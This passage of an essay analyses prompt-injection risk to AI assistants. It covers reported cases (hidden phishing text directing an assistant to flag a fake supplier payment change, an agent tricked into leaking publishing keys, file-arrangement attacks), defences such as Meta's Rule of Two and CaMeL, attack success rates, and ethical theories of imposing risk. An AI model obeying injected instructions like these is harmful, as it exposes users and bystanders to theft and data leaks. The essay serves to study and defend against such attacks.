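Google searched several monthly versions of the archive, used Gemini to sort the candidates, and had people check the results. It too found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to deter AI agents, along with a small number of injections that aimed to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication,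 because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

The archive leaves out most social media, and neither group looked at private email, where an assistant like Ana's is most exposed. The best public figure for email is the almost 10,000 injections that Microsoft's mail filter caught in four weeks, but that isn't enough to calculate a rate without the number of messages scanned. Some of the attempts are clearly criminal. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, describes a phishing email, analysed by Barracuda, whose hidden text asked the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task. An employee who trusted the summary could have paid a thief. But Arntz adds that the hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how a tool prepares the email.

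### Why nobody can calculate a rate of harm

None of the numbers needed to calculate how much harm the AI features caused per user is available for any of the seven cases. The calculation would divide the number of people harmed by the number exposed and the length of time, then subtract the rate of harm that would have happened anyway.

The known cases are a poor sample. Five of the seven concern Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, which attract researchers because they have so many users. Google also runs a reward programme for people who find flaws in its AI products, and Nassi and colleagues reported theirs through it. The security firms have a commercial interest too. AppOmni recommends its own monitoring product in its report on ServiceNow, and Truffle Security recommends its own scanner. These incentives affect where people look and how alarming their reports sound, though they don't make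 the findings wrong. A regional bank or a small mail provider could have a much less secure assistant that no researcher has ever tested.

Firms also disclose unevenly. Salesloft announced a "security issue" in Drift on 20 August 2025 and asked customers to reconnect the tool to Salesforce, but it didn't mention that anyone had stolen the keys (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google disclosed the theft six days later. Salesloft had also indicated that customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection were safe, but on 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to assume that their keys were compromised. When a firm repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers may never hear of it unless the firm or a researcher publishes it.

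Firms announce launches and researchers announce flaws, but nobody publishes a list of AI features that ran for a year without an incident. The number of people exposed is also missing. Radware says ChatGPT has more than 800 million users a week, but only those who linked an account were exposed through a connector. If between 1% and 10% of 800 million users linked one, the number exposed would be anywhere from 8 million to 80 million, so the rate calculated from the same number of victims could vary by a factor of ten.

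Even a record with no reported data losses would be hard to interpret. Statisticians use a rule of thumb that if none of *n* people suffers some harm, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If a million people used an assistant for a year and nobody lost any data, their yearly risk would seem to be under three in a million. But the rule assumes that each person's outcome is independent of the others'. A single flaw can expose everyone on a service on the same day, so a million users of one assistant are closer to one trial than to a million. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm.

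Nassi and colleagues' scoring of the Gemini attacks is the closest thing to a risk estimate in these reports. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical before Google's repairs and put the remaining risk at very low to medium afterwards. They combined a score for impact with one for likelihood, which is the average of six marks from 0 to 3 for such things as the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker needs. For example, a beginner with a laptop might be able to prepare an attack in a day and launch it at any time, knowing only the victim's email address, and the attack might work when the victim asks an ordinary question about her calendar. That attack gets four marks of 3 and two of 2, an average of 2.67, which counts as "very likely" even if no one ever attempts it. This is a sensible way to decide which flaws to repair first, but it doesn't measure how many people will suffer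 an attack, only how easy the attack is.

It is even harder to estimate how much harm would have happened anyway. Thieves took over accounts and stole email long before these features existed, and some people who lost data through an AI feature might otherwise have lost it through a weak password. A firm could estimate how much harm a feature added by comparing thefts from similar accounts with and without it. Microsoft knows who has Copilot, and OpenAI knows who has linked a mailbox to ChatGPT. Both could publish such a comparison without revealing anything useful to attackers.

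## What could firms do to reduce the exposure, and how well does it work?

A firm can limit what an AI feature can do, or it can try to make the model harder to fool. Limits are more reliable because they still hold after an attacker has fooled the model, but they also make the feature less useful. David C recommended such limits in an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

### Limiting the combination of powers

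Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, concerns three properties an agent may have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by deleting a file or resetting a password) or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent may have no more than two of these three properties within a session. A new session begins when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in its context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not operate autonomously and needs at least human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can make models reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

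Email-Bot, the imaginary assistant with the same powers as Ana's, has all three properties. Meta suggests ways to restrict one of them. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, though that fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account. It could work without access to private data, but a mail assistant could then do little. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Checking drafts would probably inconvenience Ana least, because she would keep her summaries and only have to approve what goes out. It would also protect her brother, because the assistant could no longer send his letters to a stranger on its own.

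One criticism of the rule is that an agent with only A and C can still do serious harm. Willison describes the case of Cline, a coding tool whose developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, but it had no access to the keys for publishing new versions. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could still steal the keys by using the agent to tamper with stored files that a more privileged process later relied on. The developers were slow to act on his warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version that installed an extra program.

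Cline's agent arguably had property B after all, because the stored files gave it a path to a sensitive system. On that reading, though, a firm can apply the rule correctly only if it knows everything its agent can reach. An agent can also do harm without access to secrets. For example, one that reads public comments and can delete posts could delete the wrong ones on a stranger's instructions.

With the combination of A and B, Ana could still see a false alert in a summary. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover less severe results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

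Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested it on 1,053 paid developers using its coding agent, according to Willison. During each session, the developers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic was promoting an alternative called auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions, and said it would have blocked 89% of the commands. Developers approve commands all day, so they may be unusually careless. Someone asked once a month whether to send her bank statements to an unknown address would probably do better, which is a reason for firms to save approval requests for actions that matter.

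The firm must also send the approval request to the user it is meant to protect. On a support desk, the person in the chat may be an attacker, who would approve a reset of Ana's password. Approval protects Ana only if it comes from her, through a channel the firm has already verified.

### Checks in ordinary code

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises new mail, for instance, may not need ten years of old mail. Without that access it can't leak the brother's old letters, even if it follows malicious instructions in a stranger's message. But it also can't use a letter from March to explain the one that arrived this morning. OpenAI offers a version of this in its Atlas browser, where a user can have the agent start work without being logged in to any sites.

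A firm can also check each action the model requests. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, describes a "policy engine", ordinary software that intercepts each request and compares it with fixed rules. In Google's example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Another rule might stop an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has read something from a suspicious source, unless the user approves. The $500 limit would hold even if an attacker had fooled the model completely, but it would also stop users from making larger purchases they wanted through the agent.

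For a support desk, the most important check is whether the person asking for an action is authorized to take it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check the authenticated user's authorization for every action, and that a human approve payments, data exports and access changes. These checks protect people who have never used the AI feature, and they don't require any advance in AI.

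Rules enforced by code may still have gaps, however. In January 2026, researchers showed that Superhuman AI, an email assistant, could leak dozens of a user's emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, when she asked for a summary of recent mail. The software could contact only approved sites, but one of them could store data for an attacker. In July, a researcher got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through a gap in the rules on which links it could open. Willison reports that both firms closed the gaps. Anthropic did so by no longer letting Claude follow links it found in pages it had opened, which made the feature a little less useful.

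### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that text from strangers never influences what it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

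In the simplest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can refer a customer to the settings page where she changes her password. The chatbot can't change the password, so nobody can talk it into doing so. (This wouldn't help an owner who is locked out and can't reach her settings, which is why account recovery is such a hard case.)

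Another design makes the agent fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can then change what the email says, but can't add a step or change the recipient. A third design gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only something simple, such as whether the document is an invoice. A fourth splits the work between a model that has tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools. A fifth has the model write the whole task as a computer program before the untrusted data arrives. The last removes the user's request from the model's context once the system has acted on it, in case the request contained an attack.

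All six design patterns make agents less general. An assistant told to "deal with my overnight mail" can't fully plan its work before reading the mail, because the work depends on what has arrived. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees. A firm that wants such guarantees therefore has to sell a narrower assistant.

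CaMeL is a working system that combines several of these ideas. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, while a second model, without tools, processes the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against the firm's policies, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone who has no right to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which confines a program by blocking whole channels. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still cause private data to be sent that way, whereas CaMeL can allow one message and refuse another.

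Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when it protected each agent. The remaining weakness was in the hand-offs between agents. In one demonstration, an agent passed on a summary containing an attacker's text, the next agent treated it as a trusted instruction, and job applicants' details went to an outside address. An extended version that keeps instructions and data apart during hand-offs reduced the rate to 0.0%.

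The protection made the agents less capable, though the loss was modest for the strongest models and seems to shrink as models improve. The researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their figures measure only how well it stops an attacker from changing which actions an agent takes. A firm would still have to write the policies that set who may receive which data.

### Training and filters

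Firms can train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters that look for attacks. Both inconvenience users much less than limiting what the feature can do, and a firm can update filters quickly when it learns of a new attack. But it is hard to tell how well either defence works, because one that stops every known attack may still fail against an attack designed to beat it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had let almost no attacks through in their developers' tests. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 people, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences, one that marks text by its source and one that repeats the user's request, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of the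 adapted ones. The researchers allowed themselves a lot of computing power, so these rates are for a determined attacker, and an ordinary phisher would do worse.

Collecting more attacks to train on may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack repeated many times.

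Models have improved a lot since Nasr and colleagues' work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which built the benchmark with AI developers and one British and one American government body. The test uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success in one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within fifteen. The lowest rate among other developers' models was 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

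These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that fixed attacks can give false reassurance, so it also reports harder tests. For the coding and screen-control tests below, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the tests.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with safeguards |
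|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The success rate of attacks on one product can range from zero to more than half, depending on the task, the attacker and the safeguards. Anthropic regards the test with the stronger coding attacker as a stress test, because real attackers don't usually know the target so well or get 200 attempts without being noticed.

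The coding results also show how two precautions can interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter for cyberattack content, and an older model answers the requests it flags. The stronger attacker succeeded only through the older model, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This suggests that the new model resists attacks well, but users whose requests go to the older model don't get that protection.

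Models clearly became harder to attack during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer through its screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the similar test in the table, attackers succeeded in only 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But attacks still work on the newest models. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

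In a public experiment similar to Ana's situation, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. According to Willison, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded, even though the assistant used the older Opus 4.6. Willison still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

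### From a low rate to a number of victims

Suppose an assistant obeys a hostile email 0.1% of the time, which is Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt in Gray Swan's test. An attacker who sends one email to each of a million users can expect

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 successes.

Even with only 1,000 emails, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The 63% assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one success in 200 attempts would have been almost certain. The actual figure was 78.6%, evidently because attacks failed every time in some scenarios. The expected 1,000 successes don't depend on this assumption, but they could be spread very unevenly. Anthropic notes that an attacker doesn't need to target anyone, because the same email can compromise every agent that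 summarises it. An average of 1,000 victims per million emails might therefore come from many campaigns that hit nobody and a rare one that hits hundreds of thousands.

The numbers are less alarming at the volume of attacks seen so far. If all of the nearly 10,000 injections that Microsoft's mail filter caught in four weeks had reached assistants with a 0.1% failure rate, about ten would have succeeded, so better training is clearly worth having. But sending email costs almost nothing, and attackers will send more if it starts to pay. Irarrázaval's result doesn't rule out many successes at higher volumes. By the rule of thumb for zero events, 6,000 attempts without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05%, or up to about 500 successes per million emails.

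Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still put prompt injection first in its latest ranking for language-model applications. That ranking is compatible with the small number of known incidents because of how an attack could scale.

### Release, testing and shutdown

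In a staged release, a firm gives a feature to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a flaw can reach, but it takes the firm longer and delays the benefit for everyone else. In January 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, as a "research preview" to subscribers paying at least $100 a month. By 14 January, researchers had found a way to make it leak files, and by 16 January subscribers paying $20 had access too, according to Willison's posts. A stage that lasts only days gives a firm little time to learn from it. Meta began with a limited stage for people who couldn't log in, but this did not prevent the Instagram breach.

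Outside testers can find flaws before attackers do, but a clean result covers only the attacks they tried. In a test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack he says works 80% of the time. He arranged the files around the model so that ordinary-looking work ran his code, without hiding a command for the model to obey. A test limited to injected commands would have missed this.

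Acting on a report matters as much as getting one. OpenAI pays outside researchers who show a realistic way to expose users' data. Cline received a warning for free but reacted too slowly. Microsoft had 144 days to deal with hidden instructions that could make Copilot copy them from one Word document to the next, and Willison reports that it still had no remedy for the whole class of attack.

Firms can use monitoring to catch flaws that testing misses. TechRepublic recommends logging which actions an agent takes, what data it opens and why the system allowed it, and looking for unusual sequences of powerful actions. ITPro describes a "rapid response loop" that OpenAI built to find and fix weaknesses in its Atlas browser. These measures can protect people who have no setting of their own, such as Ana's brother, because the firm runs them. They also create a privacy risk, since a detailed log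 of what an assistant read is another sensitive record to protect.

A firm also needs to be able to turn the feature off quickly without leaving users stranded. Meta's shutdown worked well, since it disabled its recovery tool on the day it discovered the flaw, but it had failed to notice the flaw for the 44 days before that. With account recovery, locked-out owners need another working way to get help, or the firm will be reluctant to shut the tool down.

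### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits or disables ChatGPT features through which data could leak, such as live web browsing. An injected instruction can still reach the model and distort its answers, but it has far fewer ways to send data to the attacker. Willison approves of the mode because its limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement. OpenAI made it available to organisations in February 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reports, and began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

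The mode is optional, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said it was "not meant for everyone". He recommended it for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle, and said the loss of functionality was worthwhile for them. OpenAI also labels some features "Elevated Risk" but lets users go ahead with them. Willison infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. That seems right, though the normal settings may still be a sensible choice for many people. People whose messages are in a user's linked mailbox would also benefit from the mode, but they depend on the user to turn it on.

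## Is it wrong to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it?

Even the best precautions leave some risk, and people like Ana's brother bear it without having been asked. Imposing a risk on someone means raising their chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does this, and so does driving to the shops. A theory of when imposing risk is wrong is of little use for judging a firm that adds an AI feature unless it implies that the roulette is wrong and the driving is permissible.

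### Two simple answers that fail

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) made famous the question of how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation, and neither of the obvious answers works.

One answer is that imposing any risk of harm on people without their agreement is wrong. In "Imposing Risks" (1986), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. Every use of a stove carries a tiny risk of this, so a right against all risk would forbid cooking and nearly everything else people do. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

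The other answer is that only actual harm wrongs anybody. This implies that a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger does the stranger no wrong if the chamber is empty. Hardly anyone believes this. Smith, in an article for the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that starts from Thomson's paper, holds that a bystander would have been justified in using even extreme force to stop the man. But because the stranger is unharmed, it is hard to say which of the stranger's rights the act infringed.

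Thomson thought that she was permitted to turn on the stove, and also that she ought not to have caused her neighbour's death. Critics find this incoherent, because she caused the death by turning on the stove. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes an alternative from John Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*. On his view, moral rules are supposed to guide people when they act, so the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would see after taking reasonable care to investigate. This standard works well for firms. Meta may not have known in April 2026 that its recovery tool would send reset links to strangers, but on Oberdiek's view that matters less than what Meta would have known if it had tested the tool with reasonable care. Trying a reset with somebody else's email address is an ordinary test.

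Nozick also considered a threshold, under which an act violates someone's rights if the probability of a harm multiplied by its size exceeds a fixed value. That value is hard to choose. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the tradition has no minimum amount of harm on which to base a threshold for risk. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm examines both thresholds and the alternative of letting people infringe the right as long as they compensate. Both approaches have serious practical problems, and Holm concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can specify the threshold.

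A strict rule against imposing risk without consent would burden a firm less than a person, though. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) proposes principles that count the rights of the people who take risks as well as the rights of those exposed. A person forbidden to cook or drive can barely live, whereas a mail company that has to ask before it connects an assistant to a mailbox, or spend another two months testing, loses some money and keeps its users waiting. We couldn't apply such a rule to everything firms do without losing buses and electricity, but a rule too strict for private life might be tolerable for product launches.

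### A rough risk for each Instagram user

The Instagram breach allows a crude estimate of how large these risks are. It affected 20,225 people, according to the notice published by the Maine Attorney General. Meta (2025) told investors that Instagram had 3 billion monthly users, and Meta (2026) reported 2 billion daily users. The table shows the number of people affected divided by the number exposed, under several assumptions.

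| Assumption about who was exposed | Victims | People exposed | Victims per million | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All monthly users | 20,225 | 3 billion | 6.7 | 1 in 148,000 |
| All daily users | 20,225 | 2 billion | 10.1 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Monthly users without two-factor authentication, if that is half of them | 20,225 | 1.5 billion | 13.5 | 1 in 74,000 |
| Everyone living in Maine and Nebraska | 67 | about 3.4 million | about 20 | 1 in 51,000 |

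The last row combines Maine's 30 victims with the 37 in Meta's letter to Nebraska. If those two states are typical, roughly a third of the victims were American, and an American user's risk was at least three times the world average. Many people in the two states don't use Instagram, so the risk for those who do was even higher.

These figures cover about six weeks. Multiplying 6.7 by eight or so would give a yearly rate of 56 per million, but that rate is not very meaningful, because word of the method was only beginning to spread when Meta disabled the tool. Meta's count is an upper bound, so no single row deserves much weight, but the risk to an average user is probably on the order of 1 in 100,000.

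This risk is smaller than many that people accept without a thought. But Nozick points out that acts too minor to worry anyone individually can add up to something frightening, with no one person responsible for the total. If someone has accounts with thirty services, and each has one incident like this in a year, her total risk is about 1 in 5,000, though each firm adds little to it.

### Adding up gains and losses

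The most familiar approach permits a risk when its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms. It comes from utilitarianism, and governments still use it in cost-benefit analysis. It allows everyday activities such as cooking, which does far more good than the occasional fire does harm, but it forbids Russian roulette because the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

To apply it, we need some values, and the ones here are invented. Suppose a stolen account costs its owner $2,000 in money, time and distress. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 gets locked out during the six weeks, and the AI tool saves each locked-out user $20 worth of trouble. With 3 billion users, 3 million are locked out, so the benefit is 3 million × $20 = $60 million. The harm is 20,225 × $2,000, or about $40 million, so on these numbers the launch was worthwhile.

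That conclusion should make us uneasy, and the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains why. If only the total matters, a large enough advantage to some people can always justify a disadvantage to someone else, and it makes no difference whether I take a risk myself or impose it on you. The firm's own gains also count toward the total. If the tool had saved users only $20 million of trouble, they would have lost $20 million overall, but the tool would still have been justified if Meta had saved $30 million on support staff.

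Defenders of adding up gains and losses reply that refusing the tool also harms locked-out owners, and that this harm should count even though nobody attacked them. They can also argue that nearly everyone benefits overall from a lifetime of such decisions. I find the point about locked-out owners persuasive. The lifetime argument is weaker because it assumes that the losses fall on different people each time, but someone with a short, valuable username is a target every time a firm makes this kind of mistake.

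The sum is also flawed because it compared the faulty tool only with no tool. Meta could have released the same tool with a working check on the email address, which would have kept nearly all of the $60 million and avoided most of the $40 million. So even the theory most favorable to the launch doesn't justify what Meta released, assuming that reasonable testing would have found the fault. From here on, it is better to treat the 1 in 148,000 as a stand-in for the risk that remains after a firm has done everything reasonable, because the theories disagree mainly about that risk.

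### Is exposure itself a harm?

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that being at risk makes a person worse off even if nothing happens. Passengers on an aircraft whose owner neglected the engine may land safely, but all of them would have preferred to fly in a sound one. If this is right, the roulette player wronged the sleeping stranger by harming him, and we don't need a new kind of right to explain the wrong.

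The best-known difficulty is working out how much harm there is. A person's risk, understood as a frequency, depends on which group we put her in. Among all Instagram users, her risk is 1 in 148,000. Among users with two-factor authentication, it is close to zero, if Meta's account is correct. Among owners of four-letter usernames who don't use two-factor authentication, it could be high. A person often belongs to more than one of these groups, yet how badly off she is shouldn't depend on which we pick.

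A defender can fairly reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, since insurers choose between such groups every day using the best information they have. But insurers do this to set a price, and they don't claim to measure an injury their customers have already suffered.

We may not need Finkelstein's conclusion. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe imagines a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Whether Beth wronged Adam is a separate question from whether the risk harmed him, so we can be confident that she wronged him while doubting that he is any worse off.

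Oberdiek explains the wrong of imposing a risk in terms of autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life, which requires enough acceptable options. Imposing a risk is like laying a trap on a path. Even if the walker never steps there, the path is no longer a safe option. In this sense, Ana's mail company took a safe option from her when it connected an assistant to her mailbox.

Jotwell (2013) makes the obvious objection in a friendly review of Oberdiek's earlier work, which is that your options return to what they were once the danger has passed. If you suffered no other harm, it is difficult to see how anyone reduced your autonomy. When Meta disabled its tool, billions of users who had not been attacked had the same options as before, and most had never known that anything was different.

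An old example suggests that taking away an option can wrong someone who never tries to use it. Suppose a guard locks a sleeping woman's door at midnight and unlocks it at six, before she wakes. Many people think he has wronged her, though she never tried the handle. But even if we accept this, how much a risk limits someone's options depends on how likely the harm is. A trap that springs half the time closes a path more than one that springs once in 100,000 steps, and the average Instagram account was still perfectly acceptable to own in May 2026.

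Oberdiek's account is more useful for explaining why it matters whether users have alternatives. If one mail company adds an assistant that users can't refuse, Ana can move to another, but if every large mail company does so in the same year, she has nowhere comparable to go. Each company exposes her to the same small risk in both cases, so a theory that only multiplies probabilities by harms would not account for her loss of alternatives.

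### Fair exchanges of risk

Everyone on the road endangers everyone else, which seems to be part of why driving is acceptable. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built a theory of legal liability on this idea. Under the theory, victims have a right to recover damages for injuries from a nonreciprocal risk, meaning one greater in degree and different in order from the risks they impose in return. Two aircraft in the same sky endanger each other, so neither pilot owes the other anything for an ordinary collision. A house beneath them endangers neither, so the owner of an aircraft that falls on it has to pay for the damage.

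With AI features, the risk between users is roughly reciprocal. Ana's weak password endangers her brother's letters, and his endangers hers. The same is true of their AI assistants if they both use them. But neither of them imposes a comparable risk on the mail company, which endangers them much as the aircraft endangers the house. That assistants are now normal doesn't excuse the company. Fletcher discusses an English case in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where both sides would have had reservoirs. However common AI assistants become, Ana will not pose a similar risk to the company.

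Fletcher's theory concerns who should pay for harm, which is not quite the same as whether an act is wrong. He discusses a Minnesota case in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm. The court agreed that this was reasonable but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. A firm could likewise be right to launch a feature and still owe money to the people it hurts. Fletcher does excuse some defendants, such as those who could not have known of the risk.

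In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) doubts that reciprocity has any moral importance of its own and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. These make the Instagram case a little less one-sided. Account owners received some of the benefit, and those who had ignored Meta's advice to use two-factor authentication could have protected themselves in a few minutes. But they did not know that a new tool had made this protection much more valuable, whereas Meta could have found out. Slavny's considerations and Fletcher's therefore support the same conclusion here, and I suspect they usually will when a large firm exposes its users to risk.

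Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from the presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk. In "Ethical criteria of risk acceptance" (2003), he argues that exposure is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A gain to somebody else is not enough. This criterion works well for driving, and it gives different verdicts for different people in Ana's story. Ana gets summaries in return for her exposure. Her brother gets nothing from her assistant, though he may have one of his own. A friend who writes to them both and refuses all AI features bears the risk and gets no benefit.

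The weak point is the word "system", which can be defined too broadly. A firm whose assistant does nothing for Ana's friend can say that he benefits from modern email, or from digital technology in general, and that assistants are part of that system. Almost any exposure could be justified this way. Hansson's defenders should insist that the system contain only risks that have to go together. Email worked for decades without assistants, so the friend can have the benefits of email without the risks of an assistant, and the mail company would need to show that the assistant itself benefits him.

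### What could each person reasonably reject?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. It considers each person's objections separately, so a million small conveniences can't together outweigh one person's ruin. This is its main attraction for people who dislike adding up gains and losses. Contractualists differ, however, on when to assess objections to a risk. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a principle by each person's prospects beforehand, while *ex post* contractualists consider how people end up, including whoever is harmed.

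The invented figures from earlier show how much these can differ. If everyone's risk is the same, each user has, before the launch, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 benefit, which is worth 2 cents. She also has a 1 in 148,000 chance of losing $2,000, which costs her about 1.3 cents. Her expected gain is therefore about 0.7 cents. Nobody has a reason to reject the launch, so *ex ante* contractualists approve it.

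After the launch, about 20,000 people have lost $2,000 each. If the firm had never launched the tool, the worst-off person would have been a locked-out owner who missed out on $20 of help. *Ex post* contractualists compare individual complaints, so for them a $2,000 loss outweighs a $20 one, even though 3 million people have the smaller complaint. They therefore seem bound to reject the launch.

Judging complaints after the outcome is known brings back something close to paralysis. Aircraft occasionally fall on houses, and the person underneath has a stronger complaint than any passenger who would have had to take the train if flying were banned. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, takes this problem seriously but argues that the *ex post* view is still viable. One possible solution is a principle that leaves the losers with smaller complaints. Endörfer suggests that prohibiting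 highly beneficial activities is often indefensible, and that a duty to compensate is likely to be an important part of the compromise. If the firm must pay each victim in full, her remaining complaint may be no larger than the locked-out owner's.

Judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand has the opposite fault. When everyone faces the same risk, it gives the same answer as adding up gains and losses across people, because each person's expected gain is just her share of the total. A contractualist who wanted to keep individuals from being outweighed by the total therefore ends up endorsing the policy with the highest total. The usual reply is that people often accept such gambles for themselves. Someone who drives across town for a better coffee accepts a tiny chance of death for a minor pleasure, and it would be odd to call the same trade unreasonable when a policy imposes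 it on her.

But the reply works only if the risks are equal, or at least favourable for each person, and here they were not. Suppose the 3,500 or so usernames that Isaac and Tan reported stolen all came from a pool of 1 million names that thieves wanted most. Each owner in that pool then had about a 1 in 286 chance of losing their name, and an expected loss of $7 against a benefit of 2 cents, so each had an excellent reason to reject the launch beforehand. The pool of 1 million is a guess, but a firm could find out roughly who its likely targets are and protect them first. If it relies on the average risk, it hasn't checked whether each person could reasonably accept the launch, and that check is what distinguishes *ex ante* contractualism from adding up gains and losses.

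### Would they have agreed?

A firm might accept that nobody agreed to the risk but argue that everyone would have. Nozick discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Charles Fried. Fried suggests that people would willingly accept a system that lets them impose "normal" risks of death on one another, because each gains the freedom to pursue his own ends in return for granting it to others. Nozick accepts that this is a natural trade, but points out that some people bear the risk without ever getting the freedom in return, such as a child killed by a passing car before he is old enough to drive.

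The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind, saying that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if I would have sold you my bicycle for $100 yesterday, you can't take it and leave $100 on the step. Defenders answer that hypothetical consent has a different purpose, which is to show that a policy respects a person's interests, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient because she would surely have wanted it.

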